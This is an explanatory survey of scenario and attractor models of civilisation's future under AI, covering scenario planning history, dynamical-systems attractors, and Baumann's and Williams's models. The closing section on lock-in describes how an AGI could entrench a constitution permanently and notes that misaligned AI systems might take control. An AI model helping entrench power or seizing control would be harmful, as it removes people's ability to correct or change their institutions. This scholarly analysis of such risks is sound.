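# Scenario and attractor models of civilisation's long-run future under AI: how they are built, what they predict and how they can guide choices

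## Forecasts, scenarios and long-run states of civilisation

Scenario and attractor models are structured descriptions of where civilisation may be heading over the coming decades, centuries or longer. Some researchers write contrasting stories about the future, others divide it into successive phases, and others look for a few stable conditions that civilisation might settle into by many routes. Military strategists and business planners developed much of the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Philosophers and risk researchers later extended it to humanity's whole future, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

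### Five terms and one question

Power over advanced AI in 2100 might lie with one government, a few companies, a treaty organisation or no human institution at all. A researcher could approach the question of who will hold it in several ways, and the field has a separate word for each.

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that people can score later. "There is a 30 per cent chance that a single government will control the most capable AI systems on 1 January 2100" is a forecast. People can check the outcome on that date, but they would need many such forecasts to judge whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

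A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. In one possible scenario for 2100, a cyberattack in the 2040s frightens the large powers into merging their AI programmes, the joint agency continues after the emergency ends, and by the end of the century its directors are accountable to nobody. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word and found a shared core: a scenario is a possible and plausible story or narrative description of the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. The review drew mainly on one school of scenario planning, so the agreement may not extend far beyond it. The IPCC (2023), the UN's climate-science panel, says scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. The US government report *Global-Change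 Scenarios* defines them by their purpose of informing decisions under uncertainty.

An *attractor* is a state, or repeating set of states, toward which a system moves from many different starting points. For example, a single body controlling AI would be an attractor if power ended up there whether the century began with two rival superpowers or a dozen competing companies. A repeating attractor would be a cycle in which power concentrates, breaks up and concentrates again. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a simple reason to expect attractors: a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either stop in one of them or start cycling through states it has already visited. The argument is sound but weak, since it sets no limit on how long this may take, and Bostrom notes that humanity has existed for far too short a time to have tried all the conditions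 open to it. The next section covers the mathematics.

A *phase* is a stretch of time with its own driving forces and a condition that ends it. In a phase model of the same question, investors might drive a race among companies until a government seizes the leading laboratory. A period of state control would follow, driven by military rivalry, until one side wins or both sign a treaty. The model specifies the order of events but need not give dates.

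An *indicator* is something observable now that is more likely under one scenario than under another. If the largest owner's share of the world's AI computing capacity rises year after year, that is evidence for the scenarios in which power concentrates. Total spending on AI is a poor indicator of whether power will concentrate, because it could rise just as fast with one owner as with a thousand.

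Forecasts, scenarios and attractor claims also differ in how they can turn out wrong. A forecast for 2100 can be checked in 2100. A scenario fails if it was incoherent or impossible, or if it misled the people who used it, but not merely because events took another course. Attractor claims are the hardest to refute. If power over AI is still widely spread in 2100, someone who expects eventual concentration can reply that the system has not yet reached its long-run state.

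### From war plans to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it, and that Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a small war growing into a large one. Writing out the sequence makes the analyst deal with details that abstract discussion passes over, and shows where a decision would change the course of events. Kahn also used scenarios as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce, a use that matters for AI.

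Critics objected that such stories could lose touch with reality and mislead people. Kahn answered that a scenario is not a tool for prediction, and that nobody can be sure a story has lost touch with a reality that is not yet known. By the same reasoning, a scenario's author cannot show that it is realistic, which leaves plausibility as the main test. Kahn himself thought plausibility unreliable, because events have repeatedly unfolded in ways that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

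Business planners then changed the meaning of "scenario". According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell described alternative end states instead of tracing the events leading to them step by step. Wilson's team attached intuitive probabilities to its scenarios, but Wack's did not.

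Shell had been planning with a system that looked six years ahead. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they work well until a major shift arrives, which is when a company needs them most. An early trial in France combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French state would liberalise its oil market, to give four scenarios. Many present-day scenario sets combine uncertainties in the same way. Wack came to think that this method alone gave managers little beyond what they already knew to be uncertain.

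So his team began to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week after the rain. In the oil market, the team compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend more revenue usefully, and found no country with plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had the oil but little reason to pump as much as its customers wanted.

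In September 1972 Shell's top managers saw six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply broke down around the 1975 renegotiation of a price agreement. In the B family, enough oil kept flowing. Wack's planning team wrote the B family to show managers how much luck their usual assumptions required, and one version depended on three separate, extremely unlikely events. The team had foreseen the disruption, but it came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than they expected. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the managers saw them.

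In the 1973 scenarios, written before the embargo, Wack's team dropped the B family and treated a rapid price rise as certain, leaving open only its timing, its size and the reactions to it. This was a forecast without a date, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintained that Shell's kind of scenario planning has never really been about predicting the future. The evidence for Shell's success also comes mainly from Wack himself. The magazine strategy+business notes that Shell made very costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s despite its scenarios, and that most companies that write scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions.

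### The world as feedback loops

While Shell was writing its scenarios as stories, Donella Meadows and colleagues used a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build a mathematical model of the world for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model tracked population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. They listed the causal links among these quantities, put a number on each link as well as the data allowed, and ran the whole model on a computer from 1900 to 2100. They then changed the assumptions and policies to see which ones mattered.

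The model is built from feedback loops. If a fraction *b* of the population gives birth each year and a fraction *d* dies, next year's population is this year's multiplied by (1 + *b* − *d*). A larger population has more births, which increase it further, while deaths reduce it. With *b* and *d* fixed, the population grows or shrinks exponentially, and at the 2.1 per cent growth rate of 1970 it doubles in 33 years. In the full model, both rates change with the other variables. For example, a larger population has less food per head, which raises mortality and so reduces the population.

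Meadows and colleagues wanted to identify the system's "behaviour mode", its general tendency to grow, level off, oscillate or collapse. They compared this to throwing a ball straight up. Anybody can predict that the ball will slow, stop and fall, but predicting how high it will go requires exact data about the throw and the wind. They concluded that unchanged growth trends would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a rather sudden fall in population and industrial capacity, but that a deliberate move to a stable equilibrium was still possible. People often remember the book as a failed forecast. Bostrom, for example, writes that it predicted collapse by the 1980s or 1990s, which does not match the book's conclusion. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios.

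### Four futures for humanity

Bostrom extended the horizon from a century to thousands of years and beyond, and sorted the possibilities into four families. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. In posthumanity, technology or wealth radically changes the human condition. A population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would qualify.

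He does not think the four are equally stable. Endless cycles of collapse need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and each cycle offers another chance to break out upward or downward. If the chance of a break were, for illustration, one in a hundred per cycle, the chance of the pattern surviving *n* cycles would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which is below one per cent by the five-hundredth cycle. The pattern can last for ever only if the chance of a break shrinks toward zero fast enough.

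Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance might prevent change. But he finds it hard to explain why technology would stop advancing. No law of physics seems to rule out further progress, and technical difficulty would only delay it. A decision to give up development would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Extinction is permanent. A posthuman civilisation could in principle stop being posthuman, though Bostrom suggests that the yearly chance of this may fall over time.

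*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies the paths civilisation could take, whereas Bostrom mostly classified conditions. Baum and colleagues define a long-term trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist. They count as human civilisation any successor, biological or not, that traces back to the present human population. They distinguish four types of trajectory: status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe, in which one or more events significantly harm it; technological transformation, in which radical breakthroughs change its course; and astronomical, in which it spreads beyond Earth. These types can overlap, since a breakthrough in AI might lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space. The scheme is therefore a poor list of attractors, which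 have to be separate from one another, but it is a convenient way to bring together research from demography, risk analysis and astrobiology. Like Bostrom, Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last.

Baum and colleagues also show how much practical advice depends on beliefs about trajectories. They take a single ethical view, on which all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and find that it could support five different priorities. If extinction is a real threat and the only thing that could change the long-run path, reducing that risk comes first. If nothing done today has any lasting effect, improving near-term welfare is the better choice. Other beliefs favour preventing lesser catastrophes, hastening new technology or hastening the settlement of space. Baum and colleagues complain that earlier writers argued for particular priorities without much careful study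 of the trajectories.

### Why AI revived the subject

Recent work mostly concerns two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Such systems could make change very fast. Bostrom traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The objection is that the easiest improvements come first, so each later step may require more intelligence than the last one added. Bostrom accepts that the explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. If an explosion does happen, institutions that learn by trial and error may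 not have time to do so.

There are also few past cases to learn from. Every past collapse of a society was local, and no civilisation is known to have built a superintelligence. Kahn had much the same difficulty with nuclear war. Some outcomes may also allow no second attempt. Extinction is the clearest example, and a political order that can suppress every challenge may be another.

People who plan under these conditions face *deep uncertainty*, meaning that they cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity will fail to survive another five centuries at 30 per cent, while the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the present century. Bostrom, who reports both figures, warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He also expects the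 list of dangers to grow, because researchers thought of many of the worst ones only in recent decades.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the tools available for thinking about AI in this position. It dates from before 2020, so its remarks on how little work existed are out of date, but its account of what each tool is good for is less dated.

| Tool | Main strength | Main weakness |
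|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination | Pull toward extremes, little accountability |
| Study within one discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions, hard to combine with other fields |
| Surveys | Snapshot of current beliefs | Poor predictions |
| Interdisciplinary studies | View of the whole problem | Groupthink, difficulty in setting the scope |
| Evidence synthesis | Broad factual base | Slow work on fast-changing evidence |
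| Extrapolation of data trends | Measurements that few dispute | Feedback and sudden breaks in trend |
| Participatory workshops | Legitimacy for policy advice | Heavy demands on participants' time |
| Video games and other interactive fiction | Room to try out alternatives | Limits on what a game can represent |
| Role-play scenarios | Joint exploration by the people affected | Dependence on who is in the room |

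No tool in the survey reliably predicts the future of AI. Avin values the tools because they widen the range of futures people consider and give people a common language for arguing about those futures. He thought realistic role-play was the most neglected of the tools, and that judgement led to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI futures.

Avin's position raises a question that applies to all the work described so far, which is whether a model of civilisation's long-run future can be a poor forecast and still be a good guide to action. Writing about nanotechnology in 2001, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that people can prepare for the future without accurate prediction if they have knowledge, attention to the present, a capacity to learn and resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that each of these depends on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if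 the lessons will still apply, and nobody can build a resilient institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand. He accepts that prediction comes in degrees, and he counts ruling out even one scenario as a degree of prediction. It is still disputed how much a model must be able to predict before anyone should act on it.

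## What it means for a civilisation to have an attractor

To say that civilisation has an attractor is to predict where it will end up, but not how or when it will get there. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it has a precise meaning, but many people who write about the long-run future use it without equations.

### States, cycles and basins

A dynamical system consists of a *state space*, which is the set of all combinations of values its variables can take, and a rule for how the state changes over time. The state space of a pendulum, for example, contains every combination of angle and speed. Mathematicians commonly write the rule as dx/dt = f(x), where *x* is the state and dx/dt is its rate of change. From any starting state, the rule traces out a path, or trajectory.

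A *fixed point* is a state at which the rate of change f(x) is 0, so a system exactly there stays there. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) calls a fixed point locally stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it converges to it. If every trajectory converges to it, wherever it starts, the fixed point is globally stable and the system has no other stable state.

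A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states that at least one neighbouring trajectory approaches, with no other closed loop immediately beside it. It is an attractor if all nearby trajectories approach it. A pendulum clock has an attracting limit cycle, because its mechanism restores the usual swing after a small push. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its swing, but a small push changes that swing slightly and permanently, so none of its loops is an attractor.

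A *strange attractor* has a fractal structure, with fine detail at every scale. Motion on it is usually chaotic, so two trajectories that start almost together soon separate, although both stay on the attractor. An observer could therefore know the range of states the system will stay in without being able to predict which one it will occupy on a given date.

An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points whose trajectories converge to it. The boundary between two basins can be a simple line or a fractal. If it is fractal, tiny differences in the starting point determine the outcome.

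Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition of an attractor and proposed a new one. Under his definition, a randomly chosen starting point must have a positive chance of ending up at the attractor, and no smaller closed part of the attractor may draw in essentially the same starting points. He deliberately did not require stability. In one of his examples, a point at angle θ moves round a circle in steps of 1 − cos θ. The steps shrink to nothing as the point approaches zero, so every trajectory ends there, but a small nudge past zero sends the point all the way round again. People who speak of attractors for civilisation nearly always mean stable ones, which is a further claim that Milnor's definition doesn't include.

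### Two stable states and a push

A small example has one variable, *x*, and one outside influence, *h*:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Suppose *x* measures how concentrated power over AI is, and *h* is a steady outside pressure such as regulation. Negative values of *x* mean power is widely spread, and positive values mean it is concentrated. Nobody has shown that power over AI follows this equation, but it is useful here because a reader can check each step.

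When *h* is zero, the right-hand side equals x(1 − x)(1 + x), so the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1. Between 0 and 1 the rate of change is positive and *x* rises toward 1. Above 1 the rate is negative and *x* falls back toward 1. Every positive starting point is therefore in the basin of +1 and, by symmetry, every negative one is in the basin of −1. A system at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest disturbance sends it toward +1 or −1.

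If the system starts at −1 and *h* rises slowly, the stable state moves up, to about −0.88 when *h* is 0.2 and −0.79 when *h* is 0.3, while the unstable fixed point moves down. They meet at −1/√3, or about −0.577, where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero. Putting that value into the equation gives *h* = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above this threshold, both fixed points are gone. At *h* = 0.4, the only remaining fixed point is near 1.16, and the system moves there.

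If *h* then returns to zero, the system stays on the positive side and settles at +1. It goes back to the negative side only if *h* falls below −0.385. Mathematicians call this *hysteresis*. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) treats the more general equation dx/dt = h + bx − x³, in which the thresholds are ±2b^(3/2)/(3√3). If *b* is negative, there is a single stable state whatever the value of *h*, and hysteresis disappears. *Resilience of networks to environmental stress* (2017) uses the same cubic form for systems that collapse under stress and recover only after the stress falls below the level that caused the collapse.

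A sudden shock to *x* can also move the system into the other basin. When *h* is zero, a system at −1 needs a shock of more than 1 to cross. When *h* is 0.3, a shock of about 0.45 is enough, although the stable state has moved only from −1 to −0.79. Near the threshold the system also recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and some researchers use this slowing as a warning sign.

The time a change takes depends heavily on how far *h* passes the threshold. If *h* jumps from zero to 1, the system goes from −1 to +1 in about 2 units of time. The same change takes about 19 units at *h* = 0.4 and more than 70 at *h* = 0.386. In these two cases, the system spends most of the time moving slowly past −0.577, where the stable state used to be, and an observer could easily mistake it for a system at rest. If one unit were ten years, the slowest change would take more than 700 years.

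### Equilibria, likely outcomes and good outcomes

An attractor is different from an equilibrium or a probable result, though in everyday use the word often means one of these. In the two-state equation, zero is an equilibrium because nothing changes there, but it does not attract other states. A limit cycle can attract trajectories even though the system never comes to rest. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, which does not imply that players who start elsewhere would reach it.

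We cannot work out how likely each outcome is from the equation alone, because we also need to know where the system is likely to start. Suppose *h* is zero and the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5. The system then has a 75 per cent chance of ending at +1. If the starting range is −1.5 to 0.5, the chance is 25 per cent, even though the attractors and basins are the same. And if the system moves slowly, its most likely state in any given year may be one it is passing through on the way to an attractor.

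The mathematics also doesn't show which outcome is better. When *h* is zero, swapping positive and negative leaves the equation unchanged, so +1 has no advantage over −1. A tyranny and a democracy both count as stable states if they recover from every revolt or coup.

### Baumann's model of the world

*Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism* (Baumann, 2020) applied this vocabulary to civilisation as a whole. Baumann objected that discussions of humanity's future tend to contrast extremes, such as extinction and utopia, and neglect less striking possibilities. He modelled the state of the world as s = (p, c, a).

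The first component, *p*, is a list of the shares of power held by different value systems, which add up to 1. If three value systems matter, *p* might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The number *c* measures cooperation among them, from 0, where everyone acts purely in self-interest, to 1, where they pursue a perfect compromise. Technological capability, *a*, runs from 0, no technology at all, to 1, where every physically possible technology is available or within easy reach. The world changes in steps according to s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t)), so a fixed point is any state where *f* is zero. Baumann lists these candidates:

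| Fixed point | Power (*p*) | Cooperation (*c*) | Technology (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One value system has all of it | Irrelevant | Any level above 0 |
| Fully cooperative multipolar outcome | Several value systems share it | 1 | Any level above 0 |
| Less cooperative multipolar outcome | Several value systems share it | Below 1 | Any level above 0 |
| Extinction | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0 |

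Technology might settle at its maximum or get stuck below it. Baumann considers a fully cooperative multipolar outcome equivalent in many ways to a singleton with compromise values. A singleton stays fixed only if its holders can preserve their goals, which may be difficult, and some value systems welcome continuing change. He thinks a civilisation could also cycle between states, and finds this more plausible for values than for technology, which tends to advance unless there is a catastrophe.

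The list is a set of possibilities. Baumann leaves *f* unspecified, so the model cannot show which of these states are really fixed points, let alone which ones attract. If every combination in the table were a fixed point at once, nothing would ever change. (Some researchers try to fill this kind of gap with expert judgements of how each condition affects the others.)

Extinction shows the difference between a fixed point and an attractor. Because extinction is permanent, a = 0 is a fixed point. But if technology usually increases, a civilisation with very little of it would tend to move away from zero. A large shock could then still cause extinction, but extinction would not be an attractor for the states around it. Baumann notes that some fixed points are not attractors.

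He is interested, for practical reasons, in how people today could have a lasting effect. A small change now might move the world into the basin of a better attractor. If civilisation never converges, a small change might still have large effects much later, but it would be harder to predict whether they would be good.

### What has to be true of the real world

The term "attractor" is more than a metaphor when applied to civilisation only if four conditions hold. Researchers must choose variables that capture what drives change, the rules of change must stay fixed for long enough, the system must converge within the period of interest, and the world's actual starting point must lie inside a basin of attraction.

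**The variables.** A rule of change exists only if the variables contain everything the next step depends on. Suppose two worlds have the same *p*, *c* and *a*, but population is growing in one and shrinking in the other. If their futures differ for that reason, no function of these three variables can describe both. Baumann's *p* also needs a complete list of value systems, and a list made in 1700 would not have included Marxism.

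Fitness is also hard to measure, even in a laboratory. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) showed that the ranking of two mutant microbes can reverse depending on whether fitness is measured per growth cycle or per generation. Cooperation among value systems is surely harder to measure than microbial growth. Baumann also points out that some features of civilisation may converge while others keep changing, so a claim about an attractor should name the variables it covers.

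**A fixed rule.** Gorban (2020) writes in *Singularities of transient processes in dynamics and beyond* that, strictly speaking, every state in the life and social sciences is transient. A fixed rule can still be a fair approximation if some processes are much faster than the one under study and others much slower. The modeller treats the fast ones as already settled and the slow ones as constant. Gorban adds that this works for a system that is globally stable and far from a critical transition.

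Civilisation may not offer such a clean separation, because new technology changes how institutions work while they are still adapting to the last change. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) includes an equation with a stable state at every value of a drifting parameter. The system can follow that state only while the parameter drifts more slowly than a critical rate. Above that rate, the system falls away from a state that would have been stable if the parameter had stayed fixed. A modeller could make the drifting quantity part of the system's state, as Baumann does with technology, but that requires a rule for how the quantity changes.

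**Convergence in time.** The formal definition of an attractor lets time run to infinity, but people who use the word about AI usually care about decades or centuries. Gorban stresses that the time to converge depends on the starting state and on how close counts as close enough. In the two-state equation with *h* at zero, a system that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.9 in about 1.3 units of time, while one that starts at 0.001 takes about 7.6. A long quiet period is also weak evidence that a system has settled. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) warns that a system that looks stable over a limited period may be in a long transition, and may eventually shift with no further change in outside conditions.

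Baumann considers the argument that, over millions or billions of years, civilisation might be likely to end up in an attractor, because a stable state lasts and random drift does not. Baumann objects that the same reasoning would apply to biological evolution, yet life has not settled into a stable equilibrium or a cycle in billions of years, even if a few species have changed very little.

Laboratory evidence strengthens the objection. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, studied nine populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved for 60,000 generations in a constant environment. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, and the other keeps rising, ever more slowly, without limit. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first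 curve predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the second 3.9 per cent. The populations gained 5.1 per cent on average. Fitness could still have a higher limit, but the bacteria had not reached one after 60,000 generations.

Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, explain why evolution may never settle. An organism's chances of survival and reproduction depend on which other organisms are present, so each change in the population alters the conditions for the next. In their simulations of a single species, competition alone kept the population changing, either in cycles or chaotically. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity*, however, reports that with two evolving traits, most randomly chosen settings led to stable communities and some led to cycles.

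Cycles and chaotic motion can be attractors too, so these simulations are stronger evidence against the idea that evolution must reach a resting state than against attractors in general. The comparison with civilisation is also loose, because no organism can decide to stop evolution, whereas a sufficiently powerful government might try to stop social change. Baumann thought it hard to see how values could become fixed in the foreseeable future without a radically different structure of society. Whether AI could bring about such a structure is a separate question. His objection does succeed against the claim that convergence will happen naturally given enough time.

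The world has only one starting point, and Baumann points out that it may not be in any basin. Milnor's definition doesn't settle whether it is, because a positive chance for a random starting point implies nothing about a particular one. A system that runs only once can still have an attractor, just as a ball dropped into a bowl once still has an attractor at the bottom. But people know this about the bowl from dropping other balls, and they can't rerun civilisation to find its attractors.

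Ecologists face a milder form of the same problem. According to Paige and colleagues, one way to show that an ecosystem has several stable states is to start with different populations under identical environmental conditions and show that they settle into different lasting states. This is rarely possible in a real ecosystem, so researchers often compare many separate patches instead. In 1974 the ecologist Sutherland declared multiple stable points "an undeniable reality" after studying the organisms that grow on submerged surfaces, but he later could not replicate the results. Researchers still disagree even about shallow lakes, which can be clear and full of plants or cloudy with algae. Since they disagree despite having many lakes to compare, a confident claim about the basins of civilisation needs a very good argument from mechanism.

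Predicting the outcome does not always require exact knowledge of the starting point. In the two-state equation with *h* at zero, anyone who knows that *x* is between 0.2 and 0.9 can predict the outcome with certainty, but knowing that *x* is in the much narrower range between −0.1 and 0.1 is not enough to predict it.

### AGI first or decentralised intelligence first

*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025) makes an unusually strong claim of this type about the order in which AGI and decentralised collective intelligence (DCI) arrive. DCI would be a network of many semi-independent participants who solve problems together without central control. Williams argues that if AGI comes first, power and resources will concentrate and competition will become permanent, whereas if DCI comes first, cooperation will sustain itself. Williams calls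 both outcomes irreversible attractors and concludes that delaying AGI matters more than aligning it with human values after it arrives.

Williams supports the claim with three mathematical models. In the most general one, dS/dt = f(S, λ), *S* is the degree of centralisation and λ stands for outside constraints such as regulation. Williams does not specify *f*, but asserts that it has one threshold beyond which centralisation becomes irreversible and another beyond which decentralisation sustains itself. A model would have to derive those thresholds. In the cubic equation, the two stable states and the value of 0.385 follow from the terms chosen for the right-hand side, and other terms would give one stable state or none.

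A model from evolutionary game theory is more definite:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

Here *x* is the share of participants who cooperate, P_C is the payoff for cooperating and P_D is the payoff for competing. If the payoffs are constant and competing pays more, cooperation dies out from any starting share below 100 per cent, so the order of arrival makes no difference. Order matters only if cooperating pays better than competing once enough others cooperate. For example, if P_C − P_D equals *x* − 0.4, a starting share of 30 per cent falls to zero and one of 50 per cent rises to 100 per cent. Williams's argument depends on payoffs of roughly this kind. Williams assumes that cooperation and competition reinforce themselves, and does not derive this from anything about AI.

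The remaining model describes a growing network in which each newcomer joins the AGI side with a probability equal to that side's share of existing connections. Williams infers that beyond a critical threshold newcomers overwhelmingly join AGI and lock in its monopoly, but the formula does not produce such a threshold. Suppose AGI has six connections and DCI has four, and each newcomer adds one connection to the side it joins. AGI's expected share stays at 60 per cent however many newcomers arrive. Early luck has a lasting influence on the shares, but they settle at some mixture of the two sides and almost never at a monopoly. For a monopoly to form, the larger side would have to attract newcomers more than in proportion to its size.

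Williams's appeal to feedback loops does not close these gaps. Paige and colleagues report a proof that a system of this general type can have several stable states only if it contains a self-reinforcing loop, but such a loop does not guarantee them. In their example of two competing species, there can be two stable states when each species harms the other twice as strongly as it limits itself, but there is only one when each harms the other half as strongly as it limits itself. The same feedback loop is present in both cases. For AI, the strength of the feedback therefore matters as much as its existence, and Williams does not estimate that strength.

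The word "irreversible" is also too strong for these models. Williams describes the lock-in as hysteresis and accepts that a large enough outside intervention could reverse it, though perhaps not without conflict. The lock-in would then be hard to reverse, which may be bad enough, but not irreversible. Williams also lists the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero, as a physical example of a change that is difficult or impossible to reverse, but warming the condensate destroys it.

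The theory also assumes that centralised intelligence will be competitive and decentralised intelligence cooperative. Baumann's model treats power and cooperation separately, so it allows for a decentralised world whose members do not fully cooperate. Williams proposes testing the theory with computer simulations, historical case studies and an analysis of real networks of researchers and computing resources, but reports no results.

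The general idea that an early lead can grow is reasonable, and other social models derive it from stated rules. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) extends a model in which people join a collective action once enough others have joined. It specifies how people in a network influence one another, and finds that some conditions give two stable levels of participation with an unstable level between them, while others give only one stable level. A comparable model of AI would have to specify what leads developers to join a centralised or a decentralised system, and show that both outcomes are stable under realistic conditions.

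## Whether AI could fix the course of civilisation

Civilisation may never settle into a lasting state by itself, but people with advanced AI might be able to make it settle. The philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. The ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in one slot, so a long history of change is weak evidence that change will continue. But friction stops the ball, and the comparison applies to history only if something could similarly stop change.

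The argument that AI could fix the course of civilisation has four premises. Past change came mostly from a few causes: death, the imperfect passing on of values, rivals and new technology. AI could remove those causes. The values and institutions in place when those causes disappeared would then last. And people can tell in advance which values and institutions would be better, so they have a reason to influence the outcome.

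### What has kept history moving

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives historical examples of what has ended regimes and changed societies. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Many governments have also fallen to coups and revolutions, sometimes because the soldiers they relied on turned against them. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

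How much of this change came from death is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, if most dictators fall for other reasons but the most durable regimes change when a leader dies. If Sandberg is right, longer lives alone would probably not stop political change.

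AI could affect several causes of historical change at once. AI systems do not age, and their owners can copy them. A government with loyal AI soldiers and officials would no longer depend on human supporters, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Once civilisation reached "technological maturity", the point at which it has invented every major technology, new inventions would stop upsetting the political order. But Finnveden and colleagues do not present their list of causes as complete, and the third premise needs a nearly complete one. If the list leaves out an important cause, removing the others might only slow historical change.

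### Lock-in as a drop in uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-run future is *locked in* at a particular time if an observer would be notably uncertain about it before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose four ideologies each have a 25 per cent chance of eventually governing the world, and a war raises one's chance to 97 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each. The war is a lock-in event, even if the winning ideology takes another thousand years to spread everywhere.

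The uncertainty in Finnveden and colleagues' definition is that of an imagined, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things such as the weather as random. The definition would be useless if it referred to just anyone's uncertainty, because then a person could lock in the future simply by learning more about it. Since the observer is hypothetical, people can only estimate what the observer would predict.

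Other definitions are narrower. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book, took MacAskill's phrase "value lock-in" to mean a point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Finnveden and colleagues' definition allows values to keep changing as long as the range of likely end points has narrowed. The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on whose abilities count. If rulers build AI guardians that do not want change, they may be able to change society but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler's hasty decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument.

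### A constitution and an AGI to enforce it

In the simplest case, a single dominant government that wants to make a constitution permanent begins by building an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Giving an AGI the intended goal is the alignment problem, which remains unsolved, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, the government could forbid faster competitors while it tested its own systems, and small errors in the AGI's values might be tolerable. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to take control, which would probably not preserve the familiar human world.

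The government then gives the AGI power. In MacAskill's version, AI police and soldiers follow the constitution, consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear, and stop anyone from building forces that are not loyal to it. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines.

Next, the government stores copies of the AGI in many places. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in the same piece of data, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in a hundred million. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so they need to be far apart.

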